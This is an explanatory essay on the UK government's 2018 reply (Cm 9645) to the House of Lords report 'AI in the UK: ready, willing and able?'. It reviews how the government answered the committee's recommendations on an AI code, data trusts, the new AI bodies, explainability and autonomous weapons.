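# The UK government's June 2018 reply (Cm 9645) to the Lords report "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?"

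## What did the Lords committee ask for, and what kind of document is the reply?

Cm 9645, *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), is the UK government's formal reply to a parliamentary inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI). The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ended that inquiry on 16 April 2018 with *AI in the UK* (2018), which closes with 74 conclusions and recommendations. The government replied on 28 June. It praised the report and agreed with much of it in general terms, but promised little that it had not already announced.

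A select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of Parliament, is a small group of members appointed by the House to investigate a subject. The members invite written evidence, question witnesses and publish their findings. They can make recommendations, but they cannot make law or give orders to ministers. The government undertakes to reply in writing, normally within about two months, and may accept, reject or postpone each recommendation. A debate usually follows, and UK Parliament's notice of 28 June 2018, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, said that the House would now schedule one.

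The House of Lords set up the committee for this one inquiry, and it ceased to exist when it published its report, according to its page on the UK Parliament website. It therefore could not call ministers back to explain their reply. The House as a whole debated the reply in November 2018, and a different committee scrutinised it much later.

The reply is a Command Paper, a document that a minister formally presents to Parliament "by Command of Her Majesty", in the words of the title page. "Cm" was the prefix for the numbered series at the time. Governments use Command Papers for major policy statements and for replies to committees. Publishing a text this way marks it as the government's official position but gives it no legal force.

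### The inquiry and its argument

The House of Lords appointed the committee on 29 June 2017 to study what advances in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the thirteen-member committee. He later told the House that the work had taken "an intensive nine-month period" (Hansard, 2018). The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge and the BBC, and a data science firm taught them to program a neural network.

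The committee used the government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. It added that current systems can usually learn. It considered only narrow systems, which do specific tasks, because it saw "little to no progress" towards machines with general intelligence. It described the opportunities and risks that concerned it as "mundane".

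For its inquiry, the committee commissioned a doctoral student, Angélica Agredo Montealegre, to research earlier British policy on AI. The government launched the Alvey Programme in 1983 with a budget of £350 million over four years, but the programme failed in its main aim of making British computing firms more competitive. The committee concluded that past policy had suffered from a lack of clear objectives and of evaluation. It also asked for annual progress reports to Parliament (recommendation 70).

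The Lords report makes its central argument late, in paragraphs 392 to 401. In the Industrial Strategy, a policy paper of November 2017, the government had said it wanted the UK "at the forefront of the AI and data revolution". Some witnesses took this to mean a race for money and graduates. The chip company Nvidia pointed to a $5 billion investment by the state government of Tianjin in China, and to an estimated $20–30 billion of AI research spending by Baidu and Google. Microsoft compared the 300,000 computer science graduates that China and India each produced in one year with 7,000 in the UK. More witnesses thought the UK could not compete on those terms, at least on investment, and the committee agreed. It called vague statements about the UK "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful". Canada and Germany had each chosen an approach that suited them. Canada was trying to draw researchers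 back from the United States, and Germany had concentrated on manufacturing.

The committee chose ethics as the UK's role in AI. It argued that democracies wanted agreed principles for AI and that neither of the two largest powers, the US and China, was likely to supply them. The US administration seemed uninterested and a few companies dominated the field there, while China showed few signs of wanting to limit the state's own use of the technology. The committee thought the UK suited the role because it had strong computer science and humanities departments, a financial technology sector for trying out ideas, leading law firms, the BBC and a long diplomatic tradition. Researchers in Cambridge had also warned the committee of an AI "arms race" in which countries might disregard safety, and the members wanted the UK to help avoid one.

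The committee acknowledged the weak point in this argument, which is that a British lead on ethics would achieve nothing if other countries did not follow. It therefore recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 (recommendation 72) as well as a code of conduct for use at home (recommendation 74). The evidence that others would follow was fairly general, consisting of a growing number of international conferences, the European Parliament's interest in the subject, and expressions of goodwill from foreign governments, including China's.

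Ministers had already taken up much of this position. They had promised in the Industrial Strategy to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data and AI, and Theresa May, then Prime Minister, had told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that she wanted rules and standards for responsible AI. This shared ground partly explains the friendly tone of the reply. The warning about vague claims had less effect. In paragraph 112 of the reply, the government wrote that it was taking steps to make the UK "a global leader on artificial intelligence".

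### The 74 items

The requests went well beyond ethics. The closing list follows the chapters of the 2018 report, and its numbers run from 1 to 74.

| Chapter | Items | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging with AI | 1–3 | A voluntary industry scheme to tell consumers when AI makes significant decisions about them |
| Designing AI | 4–17 | A voice for people whose data organisations share; systems that can explain their decisions; tools to test data for bias; a review of data monopolies |
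| Developing AI | 18–32 | A growth fund for small AI firms; more doctoral places; more visas for AI workers |
| Working with AI | 33–40 | Public purchasing that favours UK firms; adult retraining with matching money from industry |
| Living with AI | 41–50 | Social and ethical content in computing lessons; research on the use of AI to distort public opinion |
| Healthcare | 51–54 | A framework for sharing National Health Service data by the end of 2018 |
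| Mitigating risks | 55–61 | A Law Commission study of legal liability; a new military definition of autonomous systems |
| Shaping AI | 62–74 | A national policy framework; annual reports to Parliament; a global summit; an AI code |

The committee's numbered items include both observations and requests. In item 22, the committee observes that the UK does excellent AI research but has long had trouble turning it into products. In item 61, it says a panel of military and AI experts should agree a new definition of autonomous weapons within eight months. Any count of how many "recommendations" the government accepted has to allow for this mixture.

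### The AI code and the five principles

The proposal for an AI code grew out of witnesses' complaints that nobody was co-ordinating the ethical principles that IBM, the software company Sage and others had written. There was also concern about whether companies followed their principles. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how the company made sure its staff did so, he struggled to answer. Mike Lynch, another witness, argued that voluntary measures could not work while people disagreed about what was acceptable, and that only law would work. Eileen Burbidge disagreed, arguing that companies with visible ethics boards would win more customers.

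The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence opposed blanket AI-specific regulation "at this stage" (recommendation 68) and proposed a voluntary code that public and private organisations could sign. It said an outside body should check whether signatories kept to the code, and might withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases (paragraph 418). In time the code could become the basis for legislation.

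The five principles were a "starting point" for this code. The first is that artificial intelligence "should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity". The second is that it "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness". The third is that it "should not be used to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals ...". The fourth is that all citizens "have the right to be educated to enable them to flourish mentally ...". The fifth is that the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings should never be vested ...".

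UK Parliament's press notice of the same day, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), gives a slightly different fourth principle, in which citizens "should have the right" to such an education. The committee's own wording implies that they already have that right.

The principles are in paragraph 417 of the 2018 report, which is not among the 74 numbered items. Neither is the paragraph on outside oversight. Items 73 and 74, on the code, reproduce paragraphs 419 and 420. The government reprinted and answered only the numbered items, so the principles, the best-known passage of the 2018 report, do not appear in the reply.

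### Policy already under way

Much of what the government described in the reply predated the Lords report. In October 2017, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who later became head of AI at Facebook, completed an independent review for the government, *Growing the AI industry in the UK*. The Hall-Pesenti Review covered skills, access to data and the institutions that support AI. It proposed an AI Council and "data trusts", arrangements for sharing data in which each party has defined rights and duties. A month later, in the Industrial Strategy, ministers made "AI and Data" one of four Grand Challenges, the long-term changes they wanted to concentrate on. The others were clean growth, mobility and an ageing society. On 21 May 2018, Theresa May announced the first "mission" under the AI challenge, which was to use data and AI to transform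 the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030.

The money came with the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government, industry and universities. Ministers announced it on 26 April 2018, ten days after the committee published its report. The UK government (2018) said in its press release that more than 50 companies and organisations had contributed, with almost £300 million of private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated public money. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) gives a total of up to £0.95 billion, excluding a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. The plans included at least 1,000 government-supported doctoral places at any one time by 2025.

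Three new bodies were to carry the policy:

- The AI Council would bring together leaders from industry and universities to advise the government and oversee the Sector Deal.
- The Office for AI, a unit inside government, would put the deal and the wider AI strategy into effect and serve as the council's secretariat.
- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would advise on the ethical use of data and AI.

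The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* scheduled the AI Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018. Two days before that quarter ended, the government wrote in its reply that it was still considering the council's terms and members.

### The covering letter and the form of the reply

Sam Gyimah, the minister responsible for universities and science, and Margot James, the minister responsible for digital policy, sent the reply to Lord Clement-Jones with a letter dated 27 June 2018. Gyimah and James (2018) called the Lords report timely and well-informed, and wrote that they were "reassured" that its findings and recommendations "align to the Government's work" and to the Hall-Pesenti Review. They listed what a fast-growing team had already done, starting with the Sector Deal, and added that their focus was "on policy development at this stage".

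The claim of alignment is fair for much of the list, since the committee had welcomed the Hall-Pesenti Review and the new bodies. It also allowed ministers to avoid saying what they would now do differently. The claim did not hold for every recommendation, however. For example, the Ministry of Defence rejected what the committee asked for on autonomous weapons.

The UK government's reply reprints the 74 items, with answers beneath them in 119 numbered paragraphs. Some items have their own answer, while others share one. For example, the seven items on skilled developers (24 to 30) appear in a single block, followed by seven paragraphs on apprenticeships, student loans, visas and a master's programme, and the reader has to work out which paragraph answers which item. Most of the spending the government cited came from the Autumn Budget of 2017, the Industrial Strategy or the Sector Deal.

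Several public bodies contributed to the reply. The first paragraph is in the name of the business department, the digital policy department and the Office for AI. Later, the Department of Health and Social Care has "some concerns" about a recommendation on explainable AI, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body for research, "agrees" with another. The Competition and Markets Authority sets out its own plans. The tone ranges from general goodwill to flat refusal, presumably because each body drafted its own part.

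Nobody seems to have checked the reply's numbering, as eight of the roman numerals that label the items are wrong. Recommendation 23 has the numeral for 33, recommendation 69 the numeral for 64 and recommendation 73 the numeral for 68. Recommendations 40 to 43 have the numerals for 45 to 48, which appear again in their proper places, and recommendation 44 has "xlviv", which is not a valid roman numeral. The committee's own numbering is safer to use.

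A more serious slip is that the reply gives two different breakdowns of the Sector Deal's £0.95 billion. Paragraph 53 divides it into up to £525 million of new commitments and up to £421 million from existing budgets, while paragraph 113 gives £603 million and £342 million. The totals are about the same, but the share of new money is about 56 per cent in the first version and 64 per cent in the second. The 2018 edition of the Sector Deal and the web version of May 2019 both have the paragraph 113 figures, so those are right by the government's own account. Paragraph 53 does not explain its lower figure for new money.

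The last two paragraphs, 118 and 119, repeat 114 and 115 word for word. In paragraph 116, the government conceded that it had "answered in part or omitted" recommendations concerning the CDEI. It listed nine of these and explained that it was still setting the body up.

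## How did the government answer on the AI code, data trusts and the new AI bodies?

### The AI code

The AI code was one of nine recommendations that the government said it had answered only in part or omitted. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted the CDEI to draw up the code "with a degree of urgency", helped by the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It expected versions for particular sectors and wanted organisations to consider setting up ethics advisory boards (recommendation 74). The committee had in mind a practical document with concrete examples and checklists for people who design and use AI systems (paragraph 416).

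The committee saw a need for urgency because some public bodies were reluctant to share data with companies. They did not know what was acceptable, particularly after a controversial deal between DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The government had also been slow with its own guidance. It published a Data Science Ethical Framework for the public sector in May 2016, but the committee found very little reference to it afterwards.

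The UK government neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation for an AI code, and did not say who should write one or when. In paragraphs 114 and 115, it wrote that "high level themes" were emerging about the ethical use of data and AI, and that the committee's report highlighted some of them. It said many were "not inherently new or unique", although data-driven technologies were amplifying them. The CDEI would identify measures to improve the use of data and AI, and would choose its projects after a public consultation. Neither paragraph contains the word "code" or names any of the five principles.

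Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for the Labour opposition, criticised this answer when the House of Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard (2018), the official record of debates, he said that a code should give companies guidance and "regulatory security", and that clear expectations would give them and the country a competitive advantage. He did not think the government's answer was "getting behind what the recommendation was trying to do". His summary of the answer was slightly unfair because it left out the point about technology amplifying old problems. His criticism is still valid, since an old problem that is growing is a reason to provide guidance.

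Baroness Grender, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, asked ministers whether they would consider developing an ethical code. Lord Henley, the business minister who closed the debate, did not say yes or no, but said he expected the CDEI to consider such issues. He warned against regulating too early, recalling that a man with a red flag once had to walk in front of every motor car. The comparison did not really fit, because the committee had proposed only a voluntary code.

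The government's best defence is that the CDEI was not yet a working body and ministers were consulting on its remit. If they had told the CDEI in June to write a code, they would have pre-empted the consultation and perhaps made the centre look less independent. Matt Hancock, as digital minister, had already told the committee that he did not want to "encumber it with so much at the start". This explains why the government did not settle what a code should contain, but not why it gave no view on whether there should be one. It could at least have repeated Hancock's statement to the same committee that the CDEI's remit would include working with experts on an ethical framework.

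### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

In paragraph 117, the government welcomed the recommendations about the CDEI, said it would launch a consultation "soon" and promised that the committee's work would make an "invaluable contribution" to the centre's first programme. Paragraphs 118 and 119 copy 114 and 115, so the government used the same text to respond to the request for an AI code and to all nine recommendations about the CDEI, without addressing any of the nine individually there.

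Most of the nine had received some kind of answer earlier in the reply, but the answers varied a good deal:

| Recommendation | Request | Answer elsewhere in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A voice in data trusts for people whose data they hold | A promise to consider how to include representation |
| 7 | CDEI guidance on releasing public data through a single point of access, as Transport for London does | Support for the approach; nothing on guidance |
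| 9 | An urgent CDEI study of schemes that let people move their data | A separate government review |
| 10 | Guidance on the value of public data; a power for the Information Commissioner to review large data deals | Agreement that the data has value; nothing on the power |
| 13 | CDEI guidance on the need for AI systems to be intelligible | Warnings against overemphasis on transparency; nothing on guidance |
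| 57 | Advice for researchers on the possible misuse of their work | A reference to the final section, which does not mention the subject |
| 65 | Co-ordination of the new bodies by the Office for AI | Paragraphs about the Alan Turing Institute |
| 68 | No blanket AI regulation; a search for gaps in existing rules | Agreement, and a ministerial working group to look for gaps |
| 74 | An AI code | The "high level themes" |

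The government agreed clearly only with recommendation 68, which suited its existing policy. The CDEI was still being set up, which is a fair reason for delaying guidance that the centre would write (recommendations 7 and 13). It is a weaker reason for not addressing the Information Commissioner's powers, which were a matter for ministers and Parliament.

Paragraph 117's promise of a consultation "soon" was also out of date, presumably because officials had drafted it earlier and not updated it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had opened the consultation on 13 June, fifteen days before the reply, as WiredGov's *Consultation on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018) reported. DCMS named Roger Taylor as the centre's chair the same day. The consultation closed on 5 September and drew 104 written responses, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes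 response to its consultation on the creation of a Centre*.

In the reply, the government gave the CDEI's budget as £9 million and promised that its advice would be independent. In DCMS's consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the centre's role was to look for gaps in the rules, agree and set out best practice, and advise ministers on where they needed to act. It would not regulate, because the UK already had regulators for the sectors that use data and AI. Ministers considered a statutory basis critical to the centre's independence and authority and intended to provide one "as soon as possible", but would start the centre without it. DCMS would sponsor the centre, and its chair would answer to the Secretary of State for its performance, according to the UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation government response to consultation*.

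The consultation paper addressed one of the committee's worries, that the government might create another regulator by accident. Hancock had compared the planned CDEI to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator. The committee had also suggested the CDEI as the outside body to oversee the AI code, but the government did not take this up in its reply. An advisory body could have overseen the code, since the code was voluntary and withdrawing a seal of approval requires no legal power.

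In November, Lord Clement-Jones told the House that the centre was starting two studies, one on bias and one on microtargeting (the use of personal data to aim messages at narrow groups). He asked whether it would have enough resources and whether it would produce a national ethical framework. Lord Henley replied that the government would publish its response to the consultation shortly and that he expected the centre's strategy the following spring. The government published the response on 20 November, the day after the debate (Covington, *IoT Update*, 2018). Peers therefore debated the reply without the results of the consultation on which nine of its answers depended.

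### Data trusts and access to data

The government said more about data trusts, although it had not yet decided what they would be. The Hall-Pesenti Review had proposed that a data trust should "not be a legal entity or institution" but a set of relationships based on a repeatable framework. Some of the committee's witnesses imagined something closer to a co-operative, which people would choose to join and help to run. In paragraph 81 of its report, the committee attributed the co-operative version to the Hall-Pesenti Review. This looks like a mistake, because the footnote cites the witnesses and the committee complained in the next paragraph that people would have no say under the current proposals.

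Jérôme Pesenti told the committee that data trusts would develop in two phases. Organisations would first try out agreements to find a workable template. Later, a person using a website would put their data in a trust with clear rules on its use, instead of giving it to the company.

Under the government's definition in paragraph 15 of the reply, only the parties to a data trust have defined rights, and the people the data describes need not be parties. The government wrote in paragraph 5 that the Office for AI, the CDEI and the AI Council "will work together to create Data Trusts", but in paragraph 15 it was only "exploring" them.

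The committee wanted data trusts to give a voice to the people whose data they held, for example through regular consultation or personal data representatives (recommendation 4). The government said it would "consider how best to develop governance structures that would include representation". This suggests that ministers accepted the aim and left only the method undecided, but they did not set a date for the decision or say which body would make it.

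Recommendation 5 concerned small firms, which were struggling to get large, good datasets. Their bigger competitors, mostly American, could buy data or generate their own. In paragraph 16, the government suggested that small firms could use data trusts to pool resources and prepare data together. This might help firms that already have some data. It would do less for the start-ups the committee had heard about, which needed a working service to attract the customers who would supply data.

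The committee asked the government to make public data available to AI developers wherever possible (recommendation 6). The government replied that departments already published thousands of datasets, and that the Prime Minister had written to them in December 2017 asking for more and better open data. In paragraphs 23 and 24, it said that no single business should have privileged access to public data. It was considering whether to require companies that wanted access to disclose how they used the data, but wanted to test whether this would increase public trust or discourage reuse. The Office for AI, the CDEI and the AI Council would "explore" how small firms could get fair access.

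In an answer about regulation (paragraph 105), the government wrote that data trusts "will not necessarily be a legal entity", although they could be. They would operate under existing law, and businesses would need a reusable framework.

A data trust's legal form could matter a lot to the people whose data is shared. Suppose three hospitals share chest scans with a start-up building software to detect lung disease, and the start-up later wants to use the scans for an insurance product. If the data trust is only an agreement between the hospitals and the company, they can change its terms among themselves, within the limits of data protection law. Patients keep their rights under that law, but usually cannot enforce an agreement they did not sign. If an independent trustee instead controls access and has a legal duty to the patients, the trustee can refuse the new use even if the hospitals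 and the company all want it. Patients can also go to court if the trustee neglects their interests.

The hospitals and the company could also give patients seats on a board without any trustee, but only if they chose to. The government left the legal form open, which made its vague promise on representation more important. It had some reason for caution, because a trust in the strict legal sense must hold property, and the committee noted that experts still disagreed about whether data could be treated as property.

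Lord Stevenson told the House that the government's response on data trusts "again did not match up" to the committee's work. He thought it naive to expect data trusts to solve every problem that companies and individuals had with using data. He asked the government to explain more of its thinking and to say whether a person could be the legal controller of their own data. Lord Henley did not mention data trusts in his closing speech.

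The government was more definite about data portability, a person's ability to take their data from one service to another. Since January 2018, a scheme called Open Banking had required UK-regulated banks to let customers share their financial data with other companies, such as budgeting apps. The committee asked the CDEI to study this model "as a matter of urgency" and to develop similar arrangements outside finance (recommendation 9). In paragraph 21, the government pointed to a Smart Data Review, announced in a recent consultation paper on consumer markets. The review would draw lessons from existing schemes and consider how to apply Open Banking's approach in other regulated markets.

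Lord Clement-Jones praised the government's support for data portability. But the review was narrower than what the committee had requested. It covered only regulated markets and was meant to strengthen competition and help consumers find better deals, while the committee had wanted tools for sharing and controlling data in many settings. Mercedes Bunz, a researcher at the University of Westminster, had warned the committee that individual portability alone would not produce datasets large enough to build new businesses on.

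The committee also asked for the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, to have powers to review the terms of significant data deals that public bodies were considering (recommendation 10). The government's three-paragraph answer did not mention these powers. Lord Hollick, a Labour member of the committee, reminded the House that the Royal Free hospital's deal with DeepMind gave the company access to 1.6 million patient records, and that the Commissioner ruled that the deal had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. That ruling came after the hospital had shared the records. A power to review the terms in advance might have caught the problem earlier. Lord Hollick asked how the government would help public bodies to secure proper terms, and Lord Henley did not answer.

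### The AI Council and co-ordination

The government gave the AI Council a long list of work, some of it shared with the CDEI and the Office for AI:

- how to tell people that AI is making decisions about them, and whether they can opt out (paragraphs 13 and 14)
- the creation of data trusts (paragraph 5)
- fair access to public data (paragraph 24)
- skills, through a working group (paragraph 52)
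- the diversity of the AI workforce (paragraph 71)
- legal liability for harm caused by AI, including when to involve the Law Commission (paragraph 95)
- global leadership on AI (paragraph 112).

The Council had a chair by then, but the government had announced no other members. Ministers named Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI information company CognitionX, as chair on 26 June, as reported in the Jersey Evening Post's *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI* (2018). The government did not mention her in its reply two days later. In November, Lord Henley still said the Council "will go on to be set up".

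Given its purpose, the Council was also not an obvious choice for some of this work, such as advising on opt-outs or on liability for harm. In the UK Government's press release on Goldstaub's appointment, *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, ministers described the Council as an industry body whose task was to increase growth in the AI sector and promote the use of AI elsewhere in the economy.

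The committee itself had asked the Council to consider how industry should set up a voluntary scheme for informing consumers (recommendation 3). It wanted the scheme to avoid the mistakes of AdChoices, an earlier industry effort that it called largely ineffective. The government agreed to raise the matter with the Council. Until then, individual businesses would decide whether and how to inform their customers, though data protection law already placed duties on them for fully automated decisions.

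The answer to recommendation 33 is harder to understand, because it doesn't mention the Council. The committee wanted the Council to help companies of every size benefit from AI, by identifying what was helping them and what was holding them back, and by advising the government accordingly. The government answered this together with a recommendation on digital infrastructure, and all six paragraphs of the answer, 54 to 59, are about broadband and mobile networks. They include £740 million for full-fibre and 5G programmes and vouchers of up to £3,000 for small businesses. Ministers could have accepted the recommendation by repeating a sentence from the press release of 26 June, in which the government had given the Council the job of identifying "barriers to growth and innovation".

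On co-ordination, the committee mainly asked for a national policy framework for AI. The Office for AI would write it, the AI Council would oversee it, and the government would make clear which member of the Cabinet was responsible for it (recommendation 63). The committee also wanted people to know where to complain about the use of AI (recommendation 64) and the new bodies to agree their work programmes every quarter (recommendation 65). A witness, Nicola Perrin, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" even before the government announced the latest ones. Lord Henley was more relaxed, and had told the committee in his evidence that it was best to "let a thousand things bloom".

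The government answered recommendations 62 to 67 together in paragraphs 100 to 102, which are all about the Alan Turing Institute. The institute agreed that co-ordination was vital and welcomed the chance to support the Office for AI. It was planning collaborations with institutes in Germany, France and Canada, changing its fellowships and hiring more of its own research engineers, while the government looked at options for its funding. This is a reasonable answer to recommendations 66 and 67, on the institute's new role, funding and staff, but it does not address the requests for a policy framework, a responsible Cabinet minister or a route for complaints.

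The government gave partial answers elsewhere. In paragraph 111, it said that the existing governance of the Industrial Strategy would cover AI and that it might update these arrangements once the new bodies were running. In its consultation paper, DCMS said that the Office for AI would "lead coordination on AI within government". This covered much of recommendation 65, although not the quarterly agreement of work programmes. The government did not repeat this statement in its answer to that recommendation.

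Lord Stevenson complained in the debate of a "confusion of bodies" and said he could not tell from the government's response where they all sat. He did not think it enough to say that there was an Industrial Strategy "and that will do it". He asked which Cabinet committees would be responsible and how the departments would divide the work. Lord Janvrin, a crossbench peer who had not served on the committee, also asked who was driving policy in Cabinet and below. This mattered in practice because the Office for AI, a joint unit of the business department and DCMS, answered to two Secretaries of State. According to Hansard, Lord Henley mentioned both departments' work in his closing speech but did not say which was in charge.

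## Which other recommendations did it accept, refuse or leave unanswered?

Except on the AI code, data trusts and the new bodies, the government seldom gave a plain yes or no, so sorting its answers takes some judgement. In the table below, "accepted" means that the government agreed with a request and named current or planned work that would at least partly meet it. "Refused" means that it gave a reason for not doing what the committee asked, even if it did not say "no". "Open" means that it did not commit either way, though it sometimes discussed the subject at length. The table covers the main requests and leaves out the committee's observations.

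| Recommendation | Answer | Paragraph of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 48: research on AI and the distortion of public opinion | Accepted: research already under way | 80 |
| 58: misuse checks before funding AI research | Accepted: existing peer review to cover it | 97 |
| 59: AI risks in the cyber security strategy | Accepted: the digital department "will consider this" | 98 |
| 68: no blanket AI regulation | Accepted: already government policy | 103 |
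| 12: no high-impact systems that cannot explain their decisions | Refused: a risk to deep learning in healthcare | 25–28 |
| 20: a reserved growth fund for AI firms | Refused: the fund favours no sector | 39 |
| 36: public purchasing that favours UK AI firms | Refused: existing rules and channels to apply | 61–62 |
| 43: more ethics in the computing curriculum | Refused: no further changes in that parliament | 76, 78 |
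| 61: a new definition of autonomous weapons | Refused: "no plans to change" | 99 |
| 2–3: telling people when AI makes decisions about them | Open: a matter for businesses, and later the AI Council | 13–14 |
| 16: a funded challenge to build tools for auditing datasets | Open: no mention of the challenge | 29–30 |
| 30: AI skills on the visa shortage list | Open: no mention of the list | 49 |
| 31: replacement of EU research funds | Open: Sector Deal figures instead | 53 |
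| 53: a framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018 | Open: work "ongoing", no date | 86 |
| 56: a Law Commission study of liability | Open: to involve the commission "as appropriate" | 95 |
| 69: National Audit Office advice on regulators' resources | Open: no mention of the office | 106–110 |
| 70: annual reports to Parliament | Open: no mention of Parliament | 111 |
| 72: a global summit in London by the end of 2019 | Open: no mention of a summit | 112–113 |

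### What acceptance amounted to

The government most clearly accepted the advice against blanket AI regulation, but it did not have to change its position, because ministers already preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators. They offered a £10 million fund to help regulators try new approaches, but the committee had already welcomed that fund in its recommendation.

The committee wanted universities and research councils to withhold research funding until applicants had shown how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. UKRI agreed, but said that its peer reviewers already assessed ethical issues and that its existing processes would take account of concerns about AI, so applicants would apparently not have to write anything new. The digital department said it would consider AI's risks when it developed the cyber security strategy, but the government did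 not respond to the request for research on data sabotage, the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from.

The government accepted the recommendation on public opinion more firmly, because it was already studying online disinformation, including the effects of AI. It did not mention Ofcom, the communications regulator, which the committee had wanted as a partner.

The government welcomed the committee's recommendation on legal liability without agreeing to carry it out. The committee could not tell whether existing law was adequate when an AI system caused harm. If diagnostic software misses a tumour, for example, the patient might have a claim against the hospital, the doctor or the developer. The committee asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to study the question "as soon as possible". The government passed the request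 to the Office for AI, the CDEI and the AI Council, which would consider whether a study was needed and involve the Law Commission "as appropriate". When Lord Kakkar, a professor of surgery, raised liability in the November 2018 debate, Lord Henley called it "the crucial question" and referred him to the CDEI.

### Systems that cannot explain themselves

The most substantial disagreement about civilian AI concerned systems that cannot explain their decisions. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence warned in its summary that regulators might have to ban opaque technology in sensitive areas of life. In recommendation 12, the committee said it was unacceptable to deploy a system that would substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. This might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks.

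A deep neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and the "black box problem" is that nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. The health department objected that many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would depend on such networks. It said too much emphasis on transparency could discourage their use and deny patients part of their care.

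The department preferred techniques that "mitigate or bypass" the problem, such as counterfactuals. If software reads a chest scan and marks the patient for urgent referral, a counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the scan that would have changed the result. For example, it might state that the software would not have marked the patient if the shadow on the lung had measured 5 millimetres instead of 9. The department also suggested explaining how much weight an algorithm gives to each input, such as the size of the shadow or the patient's age. A doctor can check such statements against medical knowledge without understanding how the network works, but they do not prove that the software is sound. The software may also have learned to recognise the type of scanner that the cancer clinic uses, and a true statement about the shadow could fail to reveal this.

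The committee and the government largely agreed about transparency. The committee had already said that full technical transparency was difficult and often unhelpful, and that explanations would usually serve the public better (recommendations 11 and 12). The government overlooked much of this argument when it warned about "an overemphasis on transparency", and good counterfactuals might have satisfied the committee. They did disagree about systems that cannot be adequately explained. The committee would delay their use, while the department would use them to assist doctors, with the patient's informed consent.

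The department had a good case in diagnosis, where a doctor can check the result and delay also harms patients. Lord Kakkar told the House that software developed by Moorfields Eye Hospital and DeepMind showed particular promise in reading retinal scans, which could lead to earlier treatment. But recommendation 12 applied to far more than medicine. Lord Rees of Ludlow said that people facing prison, surgery or a poor credit rating would expect reasons they could contest, even if machines made better decisions on average. The government's answer was almost entirely about health and gave no reason for exempting courts or lenders.

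### Money, purchasing and schools

The committee wanted part of a £2.5 billion investment fund at the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that supports smaller firms, reserved for growing AI companies. The government replied that the fund was "sector agnostic and demand-led" and so could not reserve money for any technology. This was a weak reason, since the government had designed the fund and could have done so differently.

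A better objection is that AI companies are hard to define. Viscount Chandos, who had interests in venture capital, told the House that only 10 per cent of the companies one investor considered were pure AI developers, while the rest applied AI to something else. A fund reserved for AI companies would have given many firms a reason to relabel themselves. It was also unclear how short of capital AI firms were. The investor Eileen Burbidge had told the committee that there was no shortage at any stage. Viscount Chandos doubted this, because venture capital funds had raised $6 billion in the EU in the latest year with full figures, against $26 billion in the US and over $30 billion in China. The government did not respond to the committee's more modest request for a consultation on the subject.

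The committee wanted ministers to amend public purchasing rules so that UK-based AI firms had "the greatest opportunity to participate". The government replied that its guidance favoured no particular technology, which did not address whether to favour UK firms. It did not spell out a stronger reason for not favouring them, which was that the UK was still in the EU and EU law prevented public bodies from preferring domestic suppliers. It did offer small firms some help through the GovTech Catalyst, a £20 million fund for technology that addresses public sector problems. The Home Office set the first challenge, which was to identify still images from the Islamic State group online.

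The government's refusal on schools was partly reasonable. The committee wanted computing to include social and ethical questions again "throughout the curriculum". Ministers had introduced a new computing curriculum in 2014 and promised schools a period of stability. They also pointed out that the computer science GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16, covers the ethical and legal effects of technology. But that exam is optional, so many pupils would never study this material.

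The government did not answer the part of the recommendation about time for teachers to learn new skills. It promised at least 40 hours of training for up to 8,000 teachers, but did not say whether schools would have to release them for it. Baroness Grender treated this as a refusal, asking why the government had "rejected" the recommendation.

### The definition of autonomous weapons

The Ministry of Defence gave the bluntest refusal, which concerned its definition of an autonomous system. The definition required such a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Airforce Technology's coverage of the 2018 report explained that an automated system, by contrast, follows programmed rules. Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* gives a more common description of autonomous weapons, as those that can select, detect and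 engage targets with little or no human intervention.

The difference matters for weapons that already exist or are easy to build. A drone that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar and attacks it without human approval is autonomous under the common description, because no person chooses the target. But it is only automated under the UK's test, because it follows rules about radar signals and doesn't understand what its commander wants to achieve. The UK could therefore support limits on "autonomous" weapons that would not affect any weapon it was likely to own.

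The committee therefore thought the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It argued that the UK could not contribute properly to international debates, or provide moral leadership in them, while using the main term in its own way. It also argued that the definition made an international agreement harder to reach. For these reasons, it asked for an expert panel to agree new wording.

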